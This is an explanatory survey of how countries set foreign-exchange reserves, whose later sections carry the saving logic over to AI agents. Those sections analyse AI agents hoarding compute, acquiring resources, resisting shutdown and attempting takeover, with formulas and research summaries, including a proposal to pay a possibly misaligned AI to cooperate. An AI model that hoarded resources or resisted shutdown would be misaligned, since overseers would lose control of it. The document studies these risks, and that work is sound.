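Olivier Jeanne and Romain Rancière (2011) derived a formula for how much a country should hold in reserves. In their model, a country normally produces output of 1 and has short-term foreign debt of λ. With probability π, a sudden stop forces it to repay this debt at once and lowers output by γ. The country finances reserves of ρ by selling long-term bonds that stop paying if a sudden stop occurs. For every unit of reserves, lenders charge π to cover that risk, plus a premium δ.

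Spending in a normal year and in a crisis is then

Cₙ = 1 − mλ − (δ + π)ρ

Cₛ = 1 − γ − λ − mλ + (1 − δ − π)ρ

where m = (r − g)/(1 + g) is the cost of carrying the short-term debt when the interest rate is r and the economy grows at rate g. One more unit of reserves costs δ + π in a normal year and adds 1 − δ − π in a crisis. The best amount therefore satisfies

π(1 − δ − π) · u′(Cₛ) = (1 − π)(δ + π) · u′(Cₙ)

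If relative risk aversion is a constant σ, marginal utility is C^(−σ), and the condition says that spending in a crisis should be a fixed fraction of normal spending:

Cₛ = (1 − k)Cₙ, with k = 1 − [ π(1 − δ − π) / ((1 − π)(δ + π)) ]^(1/σ)

Here k is the fall in spending that the country is willing to accept in order to save on reserves. Substituting the two expressions for spending gives the formula:

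ρ = [ λ + γ − k(1 − mλ) ] / [ 1 − k(δ + π) ]

If δ were zero, k would be zero too, and the country would hold enough reserves to cover the whole loss, λ + γ. It holds less only because reserves cost more than the fair price of insurance.

In the benchmark calibration, short-term debt is 10 per cent of GDP, and a sudden stop has an annual probability of 10 per cent and lowers output by 6.5 per cent. The premium is 1.5 per cent, the interest rate 5 per cent, growth 3.3 per cent and risk aversion 2. These values make k 7.5 per cent and optimal reserves 9.1 per cent of GDP, slightly less than the Greenspan–Guidotti rule would require. With these reserves, a sudden stop cuts spending from 98.8 to 91.4 per cent of normal output, compared with a fall from 99.8 to 83.3 per cent without them.

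Asian holdings are much harder to explain. Korea's reserves reached 30 per cent of GDP in 2003. The next table shows reserves, in per cent of GDP, when the formula is applied to larger output losses and stronger risk aversion, with the other benchmark values unchanged.

| Output loss in a sudden stop | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 10 | Limit as risk aversion rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
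| 6.5% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| 13% | 8.7 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 15.8 | 22.7 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

Risk aversion alone cannot justify reserves of 30 per cent, because even an extremely cautious country has no reason to insure against more than it could lose. To justify that level, the output loss would have to be 27 per cent of GDP with risk aversion of 2, or 21 per cent with risk aversion of 10. Jeanne and Rancière likewise conclude that the Asian build-up makes sense only if governments expected very costly crises and were very averse to risk.

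Jeanne is more sceptical in a 2007 paper. In that version of the model, reserves can also prevent a crisis, but the estimated risk for Asian countries is so low that the model can explain their reserves only if one of the two main types of crisis costs more than 60 per cent of GDP. Optimal reserves depend heavily on the probability of a crisis, which nobody knows precisely. In the benchmark, lowering it from 10 to 5 per cent cuts optimal reserves from 9.1 to 3.6 per cent of GDP, and raising it to 20 per cent increases them to 12.2 per cent.

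Other estimates make the holdings look less extravagant. Calvo, Izquierdo and Loo-Kung (2012), in *Optimal Holdings of International Reserves*, cite work by Ruiz-Arranz and Zavadjil, who explained much of Asia's apparent excess by using the region's own crisis costs, which were higher than in the standard calibration, and its lower borrowing costs. Calvo and co-authors estimate statistically how reserves affect both the probability of a sudden stop and the output lost in one. They then find the level of reserves that minimises

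(probability of a sudden stop) × (output lost) + (cost of holding reserves)

On the eve of the 2008 crisis, only 10 of the 27 emerging economies studied held more reserves than the optimum. On average, Asian countries were above the optimum, eastern European countries were below it, and Latin American countries were close to it.

Large reserves can make sense even without risk aversion. Aizenman and Lee extend Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs to a country whose banks rely on foreign deposits, and they assume that everyone is risk-neutral. In their simulation with the most volatile withdrawals, the best level of reserves is around half of all deposits. Holding that much reduces the country's loss of expected surplus from about 15 per cent, with no reserves, to about 3 per cent.

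### Reserves as a by-product of cheap exports

A rival explanation, which economists call the mercantilist motive, is that governments accumulate reserves as a by-product of industrial policy. When a country sells more abroad than it buys, its currency tends to rise, which makes its exports more expensive. The central bank can prevent this by printing its own currency to buy dollars. Michael Dooley, David Folkerts-Landau and Peter Garber argued in 2003 that China did so to create factory jobs for its surplus farm workers. On this view there is no optimal level of reserves, because governments don't accumulate them for their own sake.

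The way Asian countries paid for their reserves gives some support to the view that they accumulated them to promote exports. According to Jeanne, net capital inflows equalled only 37 per cent of the increase in Asian reserves between 2000 and 2005, so most of the increase came from trade surpluses and other current income. In Latin America, inflows equalled 137 per cent of the increase. Countries there were running current-account deficits and accumulating reserves with money from abroad, which is hard to explain as export promotion.

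Aizenman and Lee tested the export and precautionary motives for holding reserves with data on about 50 countries from 1980 to 2000. They measured the export motive by recent export growth and by how far a country's prices exceeded the normal level for its income, since a country with an expensive currency has more reason to hold it down. For the precautionary motive, they tested whether emerging economies held more reserves after the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis.

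The crises had a far larger effect than the price level or export growth. After both crises, reserves were 5.3 percentage points of GDP higher than expected from the other variables. A price level 10 per cent above normal added less than 0.2 points. Export growth had no clear effect on reserves relative to GDP, though it had a small effect on reserves relative to the money supply. In China, reserves rose by about 6 percentage points of GDP between 1994 and the end of the decade, and the crisis variables accounted for 5 of those points. Countries that had opened up more to foreign capital also held more reserves, as would be expected if they held them as a precaution.

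The crisis variables equal 1 for every emerging economy in every year after the crisis, so they also pick up anything else that changed in those years, including a more aggressive export policy. The estimated effect of the Asian crisis was to raise reserves by 5.4 per cent of GDP in Asia and not at all in Latin America. This difference makes a worldwide trend an unlikely explanation but does not rule out a change of policy within Asia. The data also end before most of China's accumulation.

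Later research suggests that the motives for holding reserves changed over time. Atish Ghosh, Jonathan Ostry and Charalambos Tsangarides found in 2012 that protection against trade shocks was relatively important in the 1980s, and that protection against capital flight became more important as countries opened their financial markets. Holding down the currency to help exports also became more important after the Asian crisis. But Calvo and colleagues found no clear sign that this export motive explains which countries held more than their optimal reserves in 2007. Large oil producers tended to hold more, perhaps to save oil income for later.

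### Korea before and after the crisis

*International Reserves Management and Capital Mobility in a Volatile World* (Aizenman, Lee and Rhee, 2004) examines the precautionary motive in one country, comparing how the Bank of Korea managed its reserves in the five and a half years before the crisis and the five and a half years from mid-1998. Korea's reserves rose from 9 billion dollars at the end of 1997 to 155 billion at the end of 2003.

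Before the crisis, Korea tended to hold fewer reserves when it had more short-term foreign debt, as though borrowing were a substitute for holding dollars, though this relationship was mostly not statistically significant. After the crisis, it tended to hold more reserves when it had more of this debt. In a simpler comparison of quarterly changes, when the ratio of short-term debt to GDP rose by one percentage point, reserves rose by 0.4 points before the crisis and 1.2 points after it.

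Korea also opened its stock market to foreigners, whose shareholdings grew from 2 to 23 per cent of GDP. Together with short-term debt of about 10 per cent, this means that 33 per cent of GDP might leave in a panic, close to the 30 per cent that Korea held in reserves. Raising λ from 10 to 33 per cent in the Jeanne–Rancière formula gives optimal reserves of 32 per cent of GDP. Korea's reserves therefore look excessive if λ covers only debt, but about right if it includes shares. The 33 per cent figure probably overstates the danger, because share prices fall when foreigners rush to sell, which reduces the amount they can take out.

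The export motive fits some of the same facts. Korea's current-account surpluses over these years totaled $103 billion, and after the crisis each extra dollar of surplus came with 75 cents of extra reserves. But an expensive won was associated with fewer reserves after the crisis, the opposite of what the motive predicts. Aizenman and colleagues call this result a puzzle, partly because they lack a reliable measure of the won's normal value, and concede that the two motives "may be observationally equivalent" without better data.

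### What reserves cost

Safe dollar bonds pay less than a country could earn elsewhere or save by repaying its debts. At the benchmark premium of 1.5 per cent, reserves of 30 per cent of GDP cost 0.45 per cent of GDP a year. Dani Rodrik estimated in 2006 that the cost to developing countries was closer to 1 per cent of GDP, based on the higher interest rates that their private borrowers pay abroad. That cost would be modest if the reserves protected a country from a severe crisis, but high if the country never needed them.

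One country's reserves can also harm other countries. If a central bank buys dollars to keep its exports cheap, competing exporters lose sales and may feel forced to do the same. Precautionary reserves can have a similar effect if investors in a panic flee first from whichever country looks weakest. Each country then wants more reserves than its neighbours, which is impossible for all of them at once. In 2009, Yin-Wong Cheung and XingWang Qian found signs of this rivalry among ten Asian economies. It resembles the traders' hoarding in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model, but it can arise even if every country judges its own odds correctly. Jeanne adds that emerging markets' reserve purchases between 2000 and 2005 equalled about 40 per cent of the US current-account deficit, and so may have helped keep world interest rates low.

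### Reserves and swap lines in 2008 and 2020

Calvo and colleagues argue that the resilience of countries with high reserves in the 2008 crisis appears to support self-insurance. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos also found that a country's reserves in 2007 were among the best predictors of how well it came through the crisis. These comparisons do not prove that reserves were the reason, since countries with large reserves often also had less debt and stronger trade balances.

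Many governments were also reluctant to spend their reserves. Joshua Aizenman and Yi Sun found that only about half of emerging markets drew down their reserves in the crisis, while others let their currencies fall instead. A government may fear that shrinking reserves will alarm investors. Reserves it is afraid to spend do little to soften a panic, though they can still help deter one.

Korea spent some of its reserves, which fell from about 260 billion dollars in early 2008 to about 200 billion that November, but the won still dropped sharply. The pressure eased after the US Federal Reserve offered Korea a swap line of 30 billion dollars in October. In a swap, the Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and the two agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate, with interest. The other central bank lends the dollars to its own banks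 and bears the loss if they fail to repay.

The Federal Reserve offered similar lines to nine more central banks, including Korea's, in March 2020, when investors pulled money out of emerging markets at the start of the pandemic. It also began lending dollars to foreign central banks against their holdings of US government bonds, so they could raise cash without selling the bonds in a falling market. This help arrived within weeks of the shock, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to countries' own reserves.

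Swap lines and IMF loans are cheaper than reserves because a country pays for them mainly when it uses them. Calvo and colleagues find that the perceived presence of a lender of last resort helps explain why some countries deviate from their optimal reserves. But the Federal Reserve chooses which countries to help, and most emerging markets have never had a swap line. IMF credit usually comes with conditions, and many Asian governments built up reserves to avoid a repeat of 1997. Since 2009 the IMF has offered a credit line without such conditions to countries with strong policies, but few have applied. Private credit lines can be even less reliable. Argentina arranged emergency credit with commercial banks in the mid-1990s, but according to Aizenman and Lee it became unavailable as the country approached its next crisis.

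### Does ambiguity add anything?

All of these models assume that the government knows the probability of a sudden stop and how much damage it would do. None uses maxmin preferences or robust control. The robust model of small open economies by Luo, Nie and Young comes closest, but it concerns how much a country saves in total rather than how much of its wealth it keeps liquid.

To add maxmin preferences to the Jeanne–Rancière formula, suppose lenders still price the country's bonds on a 10 per cent chance of a sudden stop, but the government thinks the chance could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent. A maxmin government plans for a 20 per cent chance and raises reserves from 9.1 to 16.5 per cent of GDP, enough to cover the whole loss. It stops there because with any more, the country would be better off in a crisis than in a normal year, and the worst case would be that no crisis comes. Extreme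 risk aversion produces the same limit, so doubt about the probability alone cannot explain reserves of 30 per cent of GDP either.

Doubt about the size of the loss can raise the reserves a government holds. For example, the chance of a sudden stop might be known to be 10 per cent, while the outflow could be either 10 or 33 per cent of GDP, as in Korea without and with foreigners' shares. A government with risk aversion of 2 that gives the two amounts equal odds would hold reserves of 22.8 per cent of GDP. If it has maxmin preferences and doesn't know the odds of each amount, it plans for the larger outflow and holds 32.3 per cent. A government that accepted the even odds would hold the same amount if its risk aversion were 9.5.

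Ambiguity aversion and high risk aversion therefore justify the same reserves in this example, but different reserves when the outflow is known. If both governments were certain that only 10 per cent of GDP could leave, the maxmin government would want reserves of 9.1 per cent of GDP, while the very risk-averse one would still want 14.9 per cent. A researcher could look for this difference by comparing countries with well-documented foreign debts to those with partly hidden ones.

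As with households, the existing evidence does not distinguish ambiguity aversion from learning, since either would explain why reserves rose mainly in the region that had suffered the shock. Reserves have since fallen relative to the world economy, as one would expect if the fear has faded, but the growth of state banks and pension funds makes the trend hard to interpret.

Ambiguity also affects how far a country can rely on others. Suppose the benchmark country might receive a free swap line worth 5 per cent of GDP in a crisis. If it were certain to get the money, it could cut its reserves from 9.1 to 4.0 per cent of GDP. With a known 50 per cent chance of getting it, the country would hold 6.6 per cent. A maxmin government that cannot rule out a refusal would keep the full 9.1 per cent.

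## Whether the saving result carries over to AI agents

Governments hold dollars partly because they doubt that anyone will lend to them in a crisis. An AI agent that doubts how much computing power it will have later might save some of what it has now for the same reason, especially if its designers built it to plan for the worst. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning build such agents. A reinforcement learning agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. To do so, it needs a model of how its actions change its surroundings, which designers often estimate from limited data.

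*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore replaces the single estimate with a set 𝒫 of all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min over P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where the expectation is for policy π under P, r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. This is the maxmin criterion applied to a sequence of decisions. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective and adds a common assumption, that the errors for one situation and action are independent of the errors for any other. The imagined adversary can then pick bad odds at every step. If the chance of a shortage is between 0.4 and 0.6 each period, the agent gives five shortages in a row an 8 per cent chance, compared with 3 per cent at even odds.

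### A budget of computing power

Suppose an agent has 100 units of compute now and will receive either 150 or 50 next period. Its reward in each period is the logarithm of the compute it uses, it does not discount, and it can carry unused units forward. This is the household's problem with compute in place of money. The agent saves 11.2 units if the odds are even, and 14.6 if the chance of receiving 50 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and it plans for the worst. If a provider it trusts then guarantees it 90 units next period, the average it expects in the worst case, its saving falls to 5 units.

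People who worry that AI agents will accumulate resources may mean that agents will postpone using their own budget, acquire more, or gain control over others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a supply-chain management system that might line up backup suppliers, prefer to keep its own computing resources, and resist shutdown during critical periods, and it treats all of this as power-seeking. The saving result covers only the postponement. An agent with a reserve of 14.6 units has no more compute in total than one that spends everything today.

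Worst-case planning has a weaker and less certain effect on acquisition than on saving. It raises the reserve by 30 per cent, but raises the value of one extra unit of compute today by only 4 per cent. Attempts to acquire more can also fail. Suppose the agent can spend one unit now on an attempt that brings in four units later if it succeeds, with a chance of success between 0.2 and 0.6. An agent that averages the possible chances expects 1.6 units back and makes the attempt, while a worst-case agent plans on 0.8 and keeps its unit.

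### What the result needs

The next table shows the compute example with one feature changed at a time. The averaging agent gives equal weight to both ends of each range.

| Change to the example | Reserve, averaging agent | Reserve, worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Chance that the task continues between 0.6 and 1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Half of any unused compute expires | 0 | 0 |
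| Guaranteed supply of 90 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The same guarantee, with up to a 0.2 chance of delivering only 50 | 8.2 | 10.9 |

The original result holds only if reward is concave in compute, so that an extra unit is worth more in a shortage. If reward rises in proportion to the compute used, an agent that discounts the future at all uses all its compute at once. An agent with a limited goal may also not respond to the odds of a shortage. If its only remaining job takes 60 units next period and it will receive at least 50, a reserve of 10 guarantees success and anything more is useless.

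The saving result also depends on the task continuing. In the third row, ending the task brings a reward of 0, which is worse than continuing, so the worst-case agent plans for an early end and saves nothing. An agent that received a penalty for every step would prefer an early end, so it would plan for a long task instead. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) notes that an agent's incentives can differ from its operator's when the two face different resource limits, so the operator may not want the reserve that suits the agent.

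Compute is hard to save because unused processor time is lost, so a reserve has to be credits, money or a booking for later. The worst-case agent sets credits aside only if it expects to keep at least 68 per cent of them and trusts that they will be valid in a shortage. If it suspects that its provider will cancel credits just when supply is tight, worst-case planning can lower the reserve, as it did for the household that doubted its bank.

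Finally, the saving result carries over only if the agent has no easier safeguard than holding a reserve. A trusted guarantee removes most of the reserve, but in the last row, doubt about the guarantee restores much of it. Designers who want agents to hold small reserves may therefore achieve more by making future supply dependable than by making the agents less cautious. More data would also help by shrinking the set of plausible models.

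### Spare compute and shutdown

Spare compute is a kind of self-insurance because it makes a shortage less harmful, while preventing shutdown is a kind of self-protection because it makes a loss less likely. This parallel is inferred from insurance theory and is not an established result about AI agents. It offers tentative reassurance, because ambiguity aversion can lower the value of self-protection and so might weaken an agent's motive to prevent shutdown.

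The reassurance does not survive a closer look. For households, that result depended on the payment hurting most if the loss happened anyway. An agent has no use for compute after a shutdown, so having paid costs it nothing in that outcome. If shutdown brings a reward of 0, the most the agent would pay to reduce the chance of shutdown, per unit of probability, is

u(w) / [ (1 − p̂)·u′(w) ]

where w is its compute and p̂ the chance of shutdown it plans for. If that chance is between 0 and 0.4, the averaging agent uses 0.2 and the worst-case agent 0.4, so the worst-case agent would pay a third more. If it had to pay a period in advance, out of a known budget, the two would pay the same. Fear of shutdown can thus make an agent hold less compute and still give it as much reason to resist, or more.

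The numerator is the reward the agent loses by stopping. If designers gave the agent the same reward for stopping as for continuing, the numerator would be zero and the agent would give up nothing to avoid being stopped. To resist, the agent also needs some way to affect the decision to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the formal arguments for expecting dangerous resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

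### Reasons to acquire resources without any doubt

The best-known arguments that AI agents will seek resources rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. These arguments do not depend on ambiguity. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that knows exactly what its actions will do. They prove that the agent will take resources from a region it does not care about if doing so returns at least the resources it uses and makes a better outcome possible elsewhere.

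In their toy universe, the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it values. It can destroy a bit anywhere to gain a unit of energy and can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. If enough zeros remain elsewhere, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. This agent already trusts its model, so making it do so would change nothing. But the setup strongly favors acquiring resources, because the agent always finds the best plan and is never impatient, since only the final state counts.

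*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding deactivation. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two other states. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states, four put the highest reward in the room.

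In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad also points out that Turner and co-authors only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent will not necessarily pursue whatever is useful to it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

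*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the claim. If extra money, energy or compute improves an agent's chances whatever it wants, any agent that maximises expected utility will take it when it gives up nothing by doing so. Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and the agent's decision then depends on its goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 per cent and leaves the others at 20 per cent each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers to rule out the third, because it then gets a good outcome for certain rather than 80 per cent of the time. An agent that is happy with only one prefers to promote it, because it then gets that outcome 60 per cent of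 the time rather than 50.

The agent in the compute example is closer to the first of these, because avoiding a shortage matters more to it than enjoying a surplus, which fits with holding a modest reserve. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, call this kind of preparation goal-robust power, such as a traveller carrying taxi money in case the bus breaks down. They expect capable agents to seek it but are agnostic about whether agents will seize resources that people need, since the most robust plan depends on the goal. An AI that wants to keep calculating digits of π might do better in a thriving economy that makes computer chips than by trying to capture the factories.

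Control over other people is a further step. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose all the toppings. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers if they had a good chance of getting it, unless the attempt had serious downsides or they could already expect to do very well. A worst-case planner would have an extra reason to want such power, because it would remove the ambiguity about the future, but also more reason to doubt that an attempt to gain it would succeed.

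### A pessimist that defers to a mentor

Pessimism can also make an agent avoid new ways of acquiring resources. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent that starts with a prior weight on each of many world-models and updates the weights as it learns. The agent adds models to a set, most probable first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the set contains two models if β is 0.85 and three if β is 0.95. The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model in the set.

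The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose its next action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The probability is at least

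1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the prior weight on a particular gloomy model. This model matches the real world until the event E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as E has not happened, the gloomy model predicts the data exactly as well as the true one, so experience cannot rule it out. If β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent keeps. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Designers do not need to describe E or even think of it in advance.

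If nobody has ever bought compute from an outside provider, for example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not start doing so on its own initiative. Unlike the household, which doubted its income but knew exactly what saving would do, this agent doubts the effects of any new action. Its pessimism therefore favours doing what has been done before over building up resources. Even holding a larger reserve than ever before would be a new event. Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of the channel that delivers its reward, because under some plausible models only its operators' satisfaction counts.

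In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The true world must be among the models the agent considers, real rewards must always exceed some positive minimum, and the mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem does not restrict what the mentor does. The bound can also require a β extremely close to 1. If w_E is one in 100,000, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in ten million. The results do not specify how long the agent will take to reach the promised performance, and the agent would need far too much computation to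 build unless its models were very simple. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### When worst-case planning calls for stronger action

Economists have already debated whether doubt should make a decision maker more passive, in the case of central banks. William Brainard's analysis of 1967 favoured caution. Suppose inflation will exceed its target by x, and a rise of one point in the interest rate lowers inflation by k on average, with variance σ². A bank that wants to minimise the expected squared miss should raise the rate by

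x / (k + σ²/k)

If x is 2, k is 1 and σ² is 0.25, the central bank raises the rate by 1.6 points instead of 2, because a larger change would also make inflation less predictable. VoxEU's *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty* quotes the popular version of this advice, "in a dark room you move with tiny steps", and describes a growing literature that challenges it.

*Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) solves the same problem for a bank that knows only the range of k and minimises its worst-case loss. If k is certain to be positive, the bank should raise the rate by x divided by the midpoint of the range. The results below are for x = 2.

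| Possible effect of a one-point rise | Rise in the interest rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 2.9 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0 |

The bank is more cautious if its policy might be much too strong and bolder if it might be much too weak. It does nothing if it cannot be sure that raising interest rates would lower inflation at all. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids new actions for a similar reason.

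Early applications of robust control to monetary policy mostly recommended stronger action. In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model of the U.S. Economy*, Onatski and Stock (2000) found that robust policies were usually, but not always, more aggressive. Onatski and Williams attribute this aggressiveness to overemphasis on slow, long-lasting model errors in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*. Using a model of the US economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against unspecified errors made policy more aggressive, while guarding against errors in the economy's dynamics made it less aggressive.

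Doubt about how long a problem will last is a common reason to act early. Suppose inflation is 2 points too high and, without action, between 50 and 90 per cent of the excess will persist into next year. A rate rise of one point lowers inflation by one point, and a central bank wants to minimise the square of next year's excess plus the square of the rate rise. The bank raises the rate by 0.7 points if it gives the two extremes equal weight, but by 0.9 points if it plans for the worst. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) similarly recommend earlier rate rises in the euro area as insurance against persistent inflation.

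An AI agent with the same kind of doubt might spend its reserve instead of building it up. Suppose it has 100 units of compute now and will get another 100 next period, but a software fault will waste either 10 or 50 of the later units. It can use 35 units now to repair the fault. An agent that gives the two losses equal odds leaves the fault alone and saves 17.3 units for next period, while one that plans for the worst case repairs the fault now and saves nothing.

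## Evidence on how AI agents treat risk and resources

An agent may hold a reserve because it knows a shortage is likely, or because it does not trust its estimate of the odds. Most of the available evidence comes from tests with known odds, which can show only how the agent treats risk.

### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies an agent whose budget rises or falls by the reward from each action. When the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop. It knows the probability of every outcome and maximises total expected reward, so this is a model of risk.

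In the paper's main example, the budget is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user leaves when it runs out. The assistant can't lose more than its remaining budget, so with 10 left it treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10.

| Assistant's reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Value with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
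| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but with one round left the assistant prefers the extreme one at any budget below 50. With many rounds left, it would lose more future rewards if its run ended. If surviving this round were worth V in later rewards, the extreme answer would be worth 9 + 0.95V and asking for detail would be worth 1 + V, so asking would be better once V exceeded 160. This calculation ignores the larger budget that a good answer leaves. In the simulations, the assistant doesn't stop giving the extreme answer until the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

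The paper proves more general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the option with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it favours survival if the future is long and valuable enough, and gambles if little time remains. The long-lived agent therefore builds a buffer even though its reward is linear, much as a risk-neutral bank holds reserves to avoid the penalty for a shortfall.

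A larger penalty would not stop the gambling, because the assistant can lose only 10, whether the total loss is 100 or 1,000. The operator may bear the rest. To stop the gambling in the example, the operator would have to raise the reward for asking by more than 8.

Ambiguity could make this assistant more careful. Suppose the chance of the large loss is known only to be between 0 and 12 per cent. An assistant that averages the possibilities values the extreme answer at 8.8 and still gives it, but one that assumes the worst case values it at 7.6 and gives the moderate answer.

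### Language models and gambles with known odds

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested how nine language models respond to risk. They gave each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and varied the sure amount to find where the model switched. For a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 rather than 10, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens.

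Newer models are closer to risk neutrality than older ones. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the score rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Older models also came closer to neutrality when they explained their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, and both conditions make the calculation easier.

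However, a single test does not describe a model well. The next table shows how far below its average payoff four models valued a gamble at low and high stakes, and how they scored on the token gamble when choosing for themselves or for a human.

| Model | Discount, average payoff of $10 | Discount, average payoff of $10 million | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 9.10 | 7.98 |
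| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The dollar gamble pays either half or one and a half times its average, like the income of the household that earns either 150 or 50. A household with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would value the gamble at 13.4 per cent less than its average at any scale. These four models discount it more heavily as the stakes rise, so their choices in a trial with small sums would not be a reliable guide to how they handle large ones.

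Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that their tokens would determine how many GPU cores they or another AI received, how strongly developers steered an AI towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a human received. Eight of the nine models reacted to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards caution. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 reacted when the GPU cores were for themselves, while GPT-5.6 reacted to none of the consequences. It is unclear whether the models believed the consequences were real.

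Training may account for some of this caution. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 models, found that tuning models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

These results do not show whether the models would hold reserves. The household with quadratic utility disliked risk almost as much as the one with logarithmic utility but saved nothing against it. To test saving, an experiment would have to let a model move resources from one period to another.

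### When the model must work out the odds

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) comes closer to studying ambiguity by comparing gambles with stated odds and gambles presented only through past outcomes. Models trained to reason chose similarly in both cases, while conversational models chose quite differently from one case to the other.

A worst-case planner should be warier of a gamble it knows only from a short record of past outcomes than of one with known odds, because many different odds could have produced the same record. The reasoning models' behaviour suggests that they treat past frequencies much like known probabilities. But any record gives some evidence about the odds, and a long one leaves little ambiguity, so Ge and colleagues' comparison is not a clean test of ambiguity aversion.

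### A proposal to make AIs risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be averse to risk in money, computing power and other resources. If such an AI turned out to have harmful goals, people could pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover. Its utility function would be

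u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns. Its attitude to a given gamble also stays the same as it grows richer.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world, which would bring it a practically unlimited fortune. If it fails, it gets nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it the promised amount x. It cooperates if

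0.51 · [1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.50

which requires x to be above 100 · ln 51, or about 393 dollars. Forethought rounds this up to 394, equivalent to about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10 per cent. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98 per cent of everything it could seize.

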